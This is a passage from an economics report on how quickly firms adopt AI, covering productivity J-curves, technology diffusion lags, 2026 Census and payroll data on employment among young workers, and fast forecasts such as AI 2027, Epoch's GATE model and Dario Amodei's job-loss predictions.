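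The journal version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), concludes that total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017 once hidden assets connected with computers and software are counted. Most of the gap comes from software. Research spending makes little difference because it has grown steadily for decades. Software investment began growing quickly in the 1990s and was still doing so more than twenty years later, so the investment phase of a technology with many uses can last a long time.

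The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the ratio of hidden to measured investment stayed constant, at roughly the level in the stock-market study. The J-curve also cannot explain why growth slowed after 2004. Official total factor productivity grew 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 0.40% a year from 2005 to 2017. According to the revised working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the gap between the true and official levels was already 11.3% at the end of 2004. Its rise to 15.9% adds only about 0.3 points a year to the later period, which leaves growth at less than half the earlier official rate. Weak productivity figures during a wave of AI investment could therefore mean either that a boom is coming or that growth is weak.

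### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), including Brynjolfsson, looked for the same dip in factories that used AI. They worked with the US Census Bureau on a survey of AI use in 2021 and followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms over several years. The technologies included machine vision, which can spot defects in products, and software that predicts when equipment will fail. Generative AI was not yet widely available. Of about 28,500 plants, 22.8% used any AI (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

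Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. Plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than plants with similar equipment, size and management. A comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 showed a loss of about 2%.

Their third estimate, a loss of 44%, is far larger. Better-run plants may adopt AI more readily, which would hide some of the damage, so McElheran and colleagues based this estimate on whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. They assumed that such expertise affects a plant's output only through its use of AI. The estimate applies to the roughly 3% of plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the skills, and these plants had digitised less of their information than average. Even for them, 44% seems too large to take literally. The three methods' agreement on the direction of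 the effect is more convincing.

Much of this loss was real, unlike in the boiler example. Plants held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Workers therefore bore some of the loss before their employers had gained much from the technology.

Among firms that survived, those that used AI in 2017 later grew faster than others until 2021. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell 1.5%. The data leave out firms that failed. They also do not follow individual workers, so we can't tell whether the people who lost jobs in the dip got any of the new ones.

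Older plants suffered most. Those at least 25 years old tended to abandon routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with staff on the factory floor and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the older plants' loss. Younger firms had fewer such routines to lose. This supports the idea that the need to reorganise can leave established firms vulnerable to new competitors. Large firms do have one advantage, though. When one of their plants adopted AI, productivity also rose at their other plants that had not.

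When plant managers were asked what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43% cited its cost and 28% cited the difficulty of finding a use for it. Only about 1% mentioned uncertainty over regulations or industry standards.

### How long technologies take to reach countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimate that countries have adopted new technologies 45 years after their invention, on average. They used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Records seldom show when a technology first arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth, which is steep soon after arrival and then flattens. They estimate that steamships and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813 and in Nigeria in 1959.

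Adoption lags have become much shorter. In the 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented. Lags shortened at about the same pace before and after 1950, so the trend began long before the internet. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo applied a similar method to 31 technologies, including recent ones. The lags averaged 41 years and ranged from 117 years for the spindles used in spinning to two for 4G mobile networks.

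*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) distinguishes between two parts of diffusion, when a technology reaches a country and how intensively people there use it. Fink and colleagues do the same, and the last column of the table compares developing economies with advanced ones after allowing for when the technology arrived.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
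|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The internet reached countries about eight times faster than electricity did, but developing economies use both less than half as intensively as rich ones. The high figure for 4G does not mean that use is high, because it counts everyone who lives within reach of a network.

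Recent adoption lags are also bound to look short because the data don't yet include the slowest adopters, such as a country that will take 30 years to adopt 4G. Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend toward shorter lags, partly because their lags are counted from early inventions that were far from being commercial products. They also need panels, chargers and stronger grids, whereas the internet at first ran over existing telephone lines. Chatbots likewise rely more on existing infrastructure than robotaxis do.

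These averages cover many poor countries, and the United States has usually adopted new technology early, so they aren't a forecast for AI in American firms. They do suggest that even when a technology gets its first users quickly, we can infer little about how long it will take to be used intensively.

### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

Nearly 40% of US adults were using generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT launched. The internet had reached 20% after two years, according to Harvard Gazette (2024). Personal computers had reached 20% after three years, the earliest point that researchers could measure. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) found that use of generative AI had risen to 45% by late 2024.

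AI's lead over PCs is smaller at work. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in a working paper that workers took up generative AI about as fast as they had taken up PCs. In the published version, which has later data, workers took up AI faster.

These comparisons begin with each technology's first mass-market product. ChatGPT needed only a web browser, while the IBM PC of 1981 cost well over a thousand dollars. A worker who used a PC in 1984 was usually using one the employer had bought for a purpose, but a worker who used a chatbot in 2024 might have tried it once out of curiosity. Generative AI also spread quickly because PCs, smartphones and the internet were already widespread.

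In late 2024, 27% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% used it every workday. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that workers used it during 1% to 7% of all work hours and that it saved time equal to 1.4% of total hours.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which they did and which they did with AI. In the four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, no more than 70% of the workers who did any given task used AI for it, and for most tasks the share was below half. People doing nearly the same work therefore used AI very differently.

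Clerical workers were among those who used AI less than researchers would expect from their tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that some of these workers lack the skills and that privacy and compliance rules hold others back. Workers with more freedom over how they do their jobs used AI more. Similarly, firms in the 1990s got more from computers when they let employees make decisions.

AI use may also deepen. People who use AI for one task tend to start using it for others, so Bick and colleagues think that many have to learn to use it only once and then find other tasks for it. If so, use will deepen even without better models. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only a net 4% of firms expect to go from no AI to some over the next three years, but this forecast leaves out firms that already use AI and will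 use it much more.

### Will reorganisation go faster this time?

The PC's history suggests a rough timetable for AI. Solow made his remark about six years after the IBM PC's launch in 1981, and the productivity surge began about 14 years after the launch. The same intervals counted from ChatGPT's launch would end in late 2028 and about 2036. Large companies had computers before the PC, so counting from 1981 probably understates the delay.

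AI has several advantages over the computers of the 1980s. Most office workers already have the device they need. A company can pay by the month and stop if the tool doesn't work well, instead of spending millions before it knows whether the system works. These advantages mainly speed up first use, and they matter less for industrial AI, which may need new sensors and robots.

AI could make a bigger difference by doing some of the reorganising itself. In the SAP example, free hardware and software would have saved the company only 20% of the cost. If AI had also done half of the remaining work, the saving would have been 60%. Much of that work is cognitive. Consultants interview staff, describe how orders move through the company, write new procedures and connect old databases to the new program. AI agents can already do a good part of this.

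Other parts are harder to speed up. Managers still have to decide who loses authority, and employees have to learn new routines while serving customers. Software can copy a company's written procedures but may miss the habits that make them work, as the older factories seem to have found. Factories that used AI also tended to use cloud computing and predictive software, so companies without these may have to adopt them first. A company that designs its work around one model may have to redesign it when a much better one arrives a few months later.

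Jones, who favours a slower timetable than most AI developers do, notes that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

A single company can move much faster than an economy, because companies start at different times and some never finish. The gains from computers were largest after five to seven years, and factories that adopted AI by 2017 were growing faster within four years. Both periods are shorter than the decade suggested by the factories with cheap power and the early years of AT&T's conversion. A company that began to reorganise around AI in 2025 might therefore get most of the benefit by about 2030 to 2032, or sooner if AI does much of the redesign. Some of its employees may lose their jobs before then, since the American factories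 cut jobs during the dip.

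## What adoption and employment data show in 2026

Companies that began reorganising around AI in 2025 should be partway through, so 2026 data may show some of the effects. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked businesses about their use of AI. By November 2026 a quarter of them used it, but few had changed how they operate. The clearest sign of lost work is in payroll records, which show employers hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can partly do.

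### The Census Bureau's business survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses that have employees. The Bureau contacts about 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business gets the same questions every 12 weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study the Bureau published, reports a response rate of about 10% over the winter of 2025–26. That is enough for a steady national average, but businesses that respond may differ from those that don't.

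Until November 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% by September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. When the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", the share rose to about 18%. A boiler company that used a chatbot only to write emails should answer yes to the new question, though it could truthfully have answered no to the old one.

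The new question raised measured AI use much more in some industries than in others. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that measured use rose by 47% in professional services, from about 23% of firms to 33%, and by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question and less than three times as likely under the new one, so the size of the gap between industries depends on what counts as use. Many manufacturers apparently use AI in the office but not on the factory floor.

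Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every result since the change. Use rose from 17.3% of businesses in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Bureau then reworded the question again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have made little difference, since the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%.

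In the December edition of a Goldman Sachs tracker, 28.2% of businesses expect to use AI within six months (covered in Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That figure probably includes most of those already using it. Firms have tended to underestimate their future AI use, and current use is 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, AI use in early May 2026 was 39.7% in information (which includes software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. Retailers expected to reach only 17% within six months. By December, Goldman's tracker showed AI use above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

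Large firms are the most likely to use AI. In Willison's averages for the 12 weeks to early October, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. Fewer than 1% of firms have 250 employees or more, but they employ over half of the workforce, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. If a town has nine boiler companies with five employees each and one with 55, and only the large one uses AI, then 10% of the firms use AI but 55% of the workers are at a firm that does.

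### Most users have changed little

Bonney and colleagues analysed responses to a longer questionnaire that the Bureau added between November 2025 and early 2026. In that period 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%.

Of the firms using AI, 57% applied it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau listed. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common. These functions have the most vans, warehouses and machines, so the pattern within firms resembles the pattern between industries.

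Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms used AI only to assist workers with their tasks, not to replace or create tasks. That percentage apparently leaves out about half of AI users, who told the Bureau that AI had done none of these things. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that, among all firms using AI, it supplemented an employee's work at 44%, performed a task an employee used to do at 10%, and introduced a task nobody had been doing at 11%.

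Among firms that had used AI to replace tasks, the share saying it had replaced "a large number" rose from 2.4% in the winter of 2023–24 to 7.1% in the winter of 2025–26. Firms reporting this are still only about 0.1% of all businesses.

Tabarrok reports that 64% of AI users had changed nothing about their business to use it. Another 15% had trained existing staff, and 15% had built new workflows. In the chain from capability to displacement, most of these firms have adopted AI but have not yet reorganised around it.

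We therefore expect little effect on headcount so far, and firms report little. In the latest answers, 2.0% said AI had reduced their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier. The Bureau doesn't ask how many jobs a firm cut, so a bank that closes a call centre gives the same answer as a plumber who doesn't replace a receptionist. However, Tabarrok found much the same result after weighting firms by number of employees.

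Bonney and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to have cut jobs because of AI if they had put it into more business functions, or had invested more in training, workflows and new technology for it. After accounting for these deeper changes, firms whose employees used AI for more of their own tasks were no more likely to have cut jobs because of it. Firms that had integrated AI more deeply also tended to perform better commercially.

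We would expect this from the histories of factories and office computers, but it is only a correlation among a small number of firms. A manager determined to cut costs might put AI into more functions and cut jobs at the same time. If the link is causal, the low figure of 2% reflects how few firms have reorganised more than what happens when they do.

### Why other surveys find more use

Other measures of AI use range from 16% to almost 90%, mostly because they count different things.

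*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The consultancy McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries about their own organisations. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp, which supplies payment cards to companies, looks at what its customers buy. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's result as covering more than half of all businesses, but companies that choose a newer card provider are probably quicker than most to buy other new products.

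The polling company Gallup asks American employees about their own use of AI, and some of them use it without their employer's knowledge. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, runs an annual survey of businesses with at least ten employees.

| Measure | Who or what it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late October 2026 | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
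| Eurostat, 2025 | EU businesses that use AI | 20% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's customers that paid for AI that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published in 2026 | Firms in four countries that use AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | nearly 90% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
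| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |

The Census figure is the best estimate of how many businesses use AI, while Gallup's is more useful for judging how much work involves AI. Daily use doubled in little more than a year, from the 8% Gallup figure that Allen cites for mid-2025. Eurostat's figure for Europe has grown similarly from 13.5% in 2024.

In all these surveys, AI use is much more common than reported effects from it. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not changed their firm's employment or productivity in the previous three years. Executives who regularly used AI did so for only about an hour and a half a week. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

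The executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to add 0.5%. If every American employer cut 0.7%, about 1.1 million jobs would disappear over three years, which would be noticeable but far short of mass job loss. The executives may be underestimating how fast their firms' use of AI will grow, as firms in the Census survey have.

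### Young workers in exposed jobs

Surveys depend on managers knowing why their headcount changed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The paper follows a fixed set of firms, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

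The data show no widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms studied rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and June 2026. It rose about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen about 10% in the other three. If it had also risen 10% in the exposed occupations, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They have 89, a shortfall of 19% (1 − 89/110). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

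Employers have opened this gap by hiring less rather than by dismissing more people. Young workers left exposed jobs, voluntarily or not, at a lower rate than before. Layoff counts miss most of this change, as with the customer service teams in Gartner's survey.

The decline also depends on how people use AI in an occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues classified occupations using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks, but it did not show the same pattern where users mostly ask for help with work they still do themselves. Young workers also did worse in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice.

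Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but AI may not be the cause. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls to about nine points. Some of the gap also opened before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

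Controlling for education could also hide part of AI's effect, because graduates would be hurt first if language models are best at what people learn in college. AI's contribution could then be anywhere from a small part of the 19% to nearly all of it.

Because the payroll sample follows only firms that existed throughout the period, it can't show whether established firms are losing business to new ones. The Census survey doesn't measure this either, though it does show that firms with one to four employees are slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nine.

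### Evidence from Denmark and from new graduates

If AI caused the decline among young workers, we would expect it to be largest at the firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this in Denmark. With the national statistics office, they surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, customer support staff, software developers and teachers. In the latest survey, in late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of each person's hours and pay, then compared how these had changed for workers who did and did not use chatbots.

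The estimates show no difference and are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's launch. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

Workplaces had begun to reorganise well before any effect on pay or hours appeared. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried one at work and 28% used one daily. Where employers did none of these things, the figures were about 40% and 7%. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced.

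The Danish results weaken the case that AI caused the early decline in young people's employment, but they could miss an effect for two reasons. The records end in December 2024, when few companies let AI agents complete work alone, and the American gap has widened since July 2025. The method also compares employers with one another, so it can't detect job losses outside the firm that adopts AI. For example, comparing Klarna's staff with its competitors' would have missed losses among customer service workers at its outside suppliers.

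Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about the United States than Brynjolfsson and colleagues do. They used the government's monthly household survey to measure unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Because unemployment in this group always rises in summer, they compared the results with the previous four summers. They found no jump in 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points and did not change the conclusion.

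Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is still employed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs nearly offset the losses, so total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%. Fairlie and Wu would count the graduate in the shop as employed, though the job probably pays less and may teach little that leads to a professional career. Household surveys also reach few recent graduates each month, so they can miss a moderate change.

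So far young Americans seem to be finding other work, as young women did after AT&T replaced its telephone operators. For this to continue, jobs less exposed to AI must keep growing, and the November figures were not encouraging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that payrolls fell by 6,000, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

### Layoffs and productivity

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, by Goldman's count, or about 5,000 a month in an economy with about 160 million payroll jobs. The count excludes hiring freezes and depends on the reasons companies choose to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI's effect on jobs can't have shrunk thirtyfold in five months. A few large announcements may account for much of the difference,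 or companies may have become less inclined to blame AI.

Goldman also estimated in June that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, including jobs that employers never filled. Over a year, that would be less than 0.1% of all American jobs. Goldman finds weaker job growth and higher unemployment in industries that use more AI. Meanwhile, building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above its usual trend since 2022. These jobs need physical work that AI can't yet do, though many will end when the buildings are finished.

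Low layoffs in a good year may be misleading, because companies may be delaying cuts they could already make. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs showing that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. An employer may keep clerks it no longer needs while business is good, then cut them all when sales fall. Goldman expected in November that employers would hire and fire few people for another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. If Briggs is right, part of the delay comes from the business cycle rather than the need for vans, depots or reorganisation, and a recession could end that part within months.

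Productivity figures are just as hard to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That is above the 1.3% average of the decade after 2004, below the 2.8% of the computer boom, and at the low end of the past two years' range. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI was saving 1.4% of work hours by late 2024. If all the saved time had become extra output over two years, it would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is no more than the normal variation in these figures. The dip of a productivity J-curve could also be hiding some gains.

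### What the gap between industries proves

The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* ranks industries by AI use, based on Census Bureau figures. Information, professional services, education and finance lead, while agriculture, transportation and construction lag. The lower rankings could mean that reliance on trucks, sites and crews slows AI adoption, but they could also mean that AI has fewer uses in these industries.

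Suppose office work takes up 80% of paid hours at an insurance company and 20% at a construction company, and both use AI for 30% of their office work. AI is then used in 24% of the insurer's hours and 6% of the construction company's, a fourfold difference even though both use it for the same share of office work. If the construction company used AI for only 10% of its office work, its share would be 2%. Of the resulting 22-point gap, 18 points would come from the difference in the kind of work the companies do and only four from slower adoption.

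The Census survey can't make this separation because it counts a firm as a user if the firm uses AI for anything. Nearly every construction company writes emails, and writing is the most common use of generative AI, so a lack of suitable tasks can't fully explain why so many of them report not using AI. Owning trucks doesn't explain it either, because it doesn't prevent a company from using a chatbot. More likely, the saving is too small for a busy owner to bother with, or the owner doesn't know what the tools can do.

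Firms' own explanations are consistent with this. Over half of US businesses said they did not plan to use AI in the next six months. Their most common reason was that AI was "not applicable" to their business, followed by a lack of knowledge about what it can do. The NC Department of Commerce concludes that relevance and awareness are larger obstacles than cost or technical readiness. If many firms wanted to use AI but lacked the equipment or systems for it, we would expect cost and technical readiness to be the larger obstacles.

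Firms may answer "not applicable" for different reasons. A roofer who works with one assistant and has little paperwork may be right that AI would be of little use. A plumber with three people answering phones may give the same answer without knowing that a program could book the visits. A haulage company may give it because nobody sells a driverless truck suited to its routes, though it would buy one if it could. Of these, only the haulage company is waiting for something like an operational complement, namely suitable vehicles, depots and permits.

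Other data suggest that AI has more uses in physical industries than the business survey implies. Allen reports that about 63% of finance workers and 40% of manufacturing workers used generative AI at work in late 2025, and the manufacturing share had risen 14.5 points in a year. The gap between the two industries is smaller among workers than among firms, partly because a few large manufacturers employ many of the workers. AI use also depends on the type of work within a sector. Kent Applied finds that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, though both handle private medical records.

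The boiler company already has the complements that a booking program needs. Its technicians and vans don't delay the program, but they limit how much of the company's work it can replace. Low AI use in physical industries is therefore better evidence that AI can displace little of the work there for now than that operations are delaying displacement. If robots became able to do the physical work, AI could displace more of it, and we would then find out how long depots, permits and repairs delay the robots.

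Three kinds of data would help to separate delay from a lack of suitable work:

- Use of AI for the same task in different industries. If invoicing clerks in construction use AI as much as invoicing clerks in insurance, the difference between the industries comes from the mix of work.
- A follow-up question for firms that answer "not applicable". The Bureau could ask whether they would use AI if it were free and made no mistakes, and if not, what else they would need.
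- Comparisons between similar firms that differ in one complement, as Fiszbein and colleagues compared factories near and far from cheap power. If boiler companies that had already put their technicians' calendars into software adopt AI sooner and cut more clerks, the missing calendars were delaying the others.

More rounds of the current survey would settle this only slowly. The table projects the Census Bureau's national figures along an S-shaped diffusion curve fitted to the rise from 17.3% to 25.0% in the year to November 2026. Each row assumes a different ceiling on the share of businesses that will ever use AI.

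| Ceiling | November 2027 | November 2028 | November 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of businesses | 35% | 47% | 70% |
| 60% of businesses | 34% | 42% | 53% |
| 40% of businesses | 32% | 36% | 39% |

The survey's results often move by half a point or more between rounds, so a year from now we could barely tell a ceiling of 60% from one of 100%. By late 2028 the difference would be clear, if the Bureau doesn't reword the question again. The two ceilings are harder to tell apart in construction or retail, where the Bureau has fewer answers and use is growing from a lower level. A firm that writes its emails with AI would count as a user in every row, whether or not it needed fewer people.

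## What fast forecasts assume about complements

The Census survey may not show how far AI adoption will go until late 2028, so forecasters have to assume how quickly firms will act. Some expect AI to put millions of people out of work by then, while others expect comparable changes to take decades. They disagree both about how capable AI will become and about how much depots, staff, procedures and established firms will slow these changes.

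### A scenario that builds new factories

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By December 2027, its AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Until mid-2027 the scenario's economy looks much like the real one. In late 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others, junior programmers struggle to find work, and bureaucracy slows the Defense Department's use of AI. The 2026 data on adoption and jobs are therefore weak evidence against the scenario. In July 2027 OpenBrain begins selling a cheap AI remote worker. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers, but consultants who help businesses integrate AI do very well, so reorganising a business around AI is evidently still difficult.

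In the forecast, most operational constraints disappear in 2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones where they waive red tape and let AI plan the factories. The AI directs construction workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories. By the end of the year, the factories make a million robots a month. At that rate, a year's production would be 22 times the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024.

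The zones have no old procedures to change. Governments waive permits, investors supply trillions of dollars, and high pay attracts displaced workers to do the physical work. The remaining limit is how fast people and robots can put up buildings and install machines. The scenario's precedent is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. But Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944, even with wartime priority. A superhuman planner might avoid many of Ford's mistakes, but in the scenario it has less than a year.

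The scenario barely covers established firms or unemployment. In it, start-ups threaten almost every office profession, and workers lose jobs in 2028, but AI advisers in government manage the transition so well that those workers are happy to be replaced.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team chose a detailed forecast because it gives people something specific to test, even though a vague one is more likely to be true. The team has moved its dates both earlier and later. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

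In August the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. One of its methods uses Kokotajlo's estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain over unaided speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.2 times, the top of the range that METR measured, the date moves to about May 2029.

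These dates assume that AI companies move as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. They also concern the industry with the fewest operational complements. An AI company's programmers work on its own computers, and it can replace them without vans or customers' permission.

### Models in which firms adopt at once

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that the research organisation Epoch AI built to study how AI could speed up economic growth. In the simulation, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which increase the share of work tasks that AI can do. Automation then raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. Tasks are complements, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, so the tasks left to people hold back total output.

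GATE includes one physical limit on speed, because building quickly costs more than building slowly. Adding an amount I to a capital stock K costs I + a × I²/(2K), where a is roughly the time in which the economy could double its capital without serious extra cost. Suppose a is one year and the stock is worth $100 trillion. Adding $10 trillion in a year costs $10.5 trillion, but doubling the stock costs $150 trillion. Factories, chargers and depots are therefore built late if society needs them all at once.

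GATE has no firms, so neither reorganisation nor incumbents' assets can slow adoption. An imaginary planner puts every worker and machine where they are most useful, which makes the adoption lag zero. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out competition, and that the model does not distinguish physical tasks from cognitive ones or include rules that keep AI out of certain occupations. They also leave out AI's effect on research in other fields, which could make GATE's growth too slow.

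GATE's assumption about displaced workers has a large effect on output. By default, they move at once to tasks that AI can't do. In the alternative setting, they never work again. Suppose AI can do an unlimited amount of half of all tasks, and σ is 0.5. The economy's total labour input doubles if the displaced workers stay idle and quadruples if they all move to the remaining tasks. Real workers would fall somewhere in between, so GATE can forecast rapid growth but can't realistically forecast job losses.

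The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also link automation to computing power in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, wages can rise while investment in machines and buildings makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but fall if automation moves faster than investment. A shortage of a complement that nobody can produce more of, such as land, slows output without protecting workers, and may make the fall in wages worse.

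In a 2023 statement to the US Senate, Korinek proposed planning for scenarios in which AI can automate most work within 5 to 20 years. That range covers only the time until AI is capable of the work. If established firms took 15 years on average to adopt AI once it had that capability, half of them would still not have adopted it after ten years.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. He had already argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that once intelligence is abundant, progress will depend on complements such as the speed of experiments, the supply of data, and laws.

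In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accepts that many companies will take years to adopt AI. His forecast therefore allows up to five years, although he expects AI that could do most or all jobs much sooner. He doubts the delay will last longer, because he expects start-ups to either help slow companies adopt AI or take their customers.

Early losses are reasonable to expect in entry-level office jobs, since much of the work is cognitive and supervisors already check it. Amodei sells the technology and benefits if people think it is powerful, although warning of mass unemployment also invites regulation. PBS's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's impact on jobs and the economy.

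### From layoffs to falling spending

Citrini Research goes further than Amodei by describing how the job losses could feed on themselves:

1. AI improves, so companies lay off office staff and spend part of the savings on more AI.
2. The displaced workers take worse jobs, which pushes down pay in those jobs too. In the essay, a product manager who earned $180,000 ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver.
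3. They spend less, and people who fear losing their own jobs save more.
4. Companies that sell to them lose income, so they cut more staff and buy more AI.

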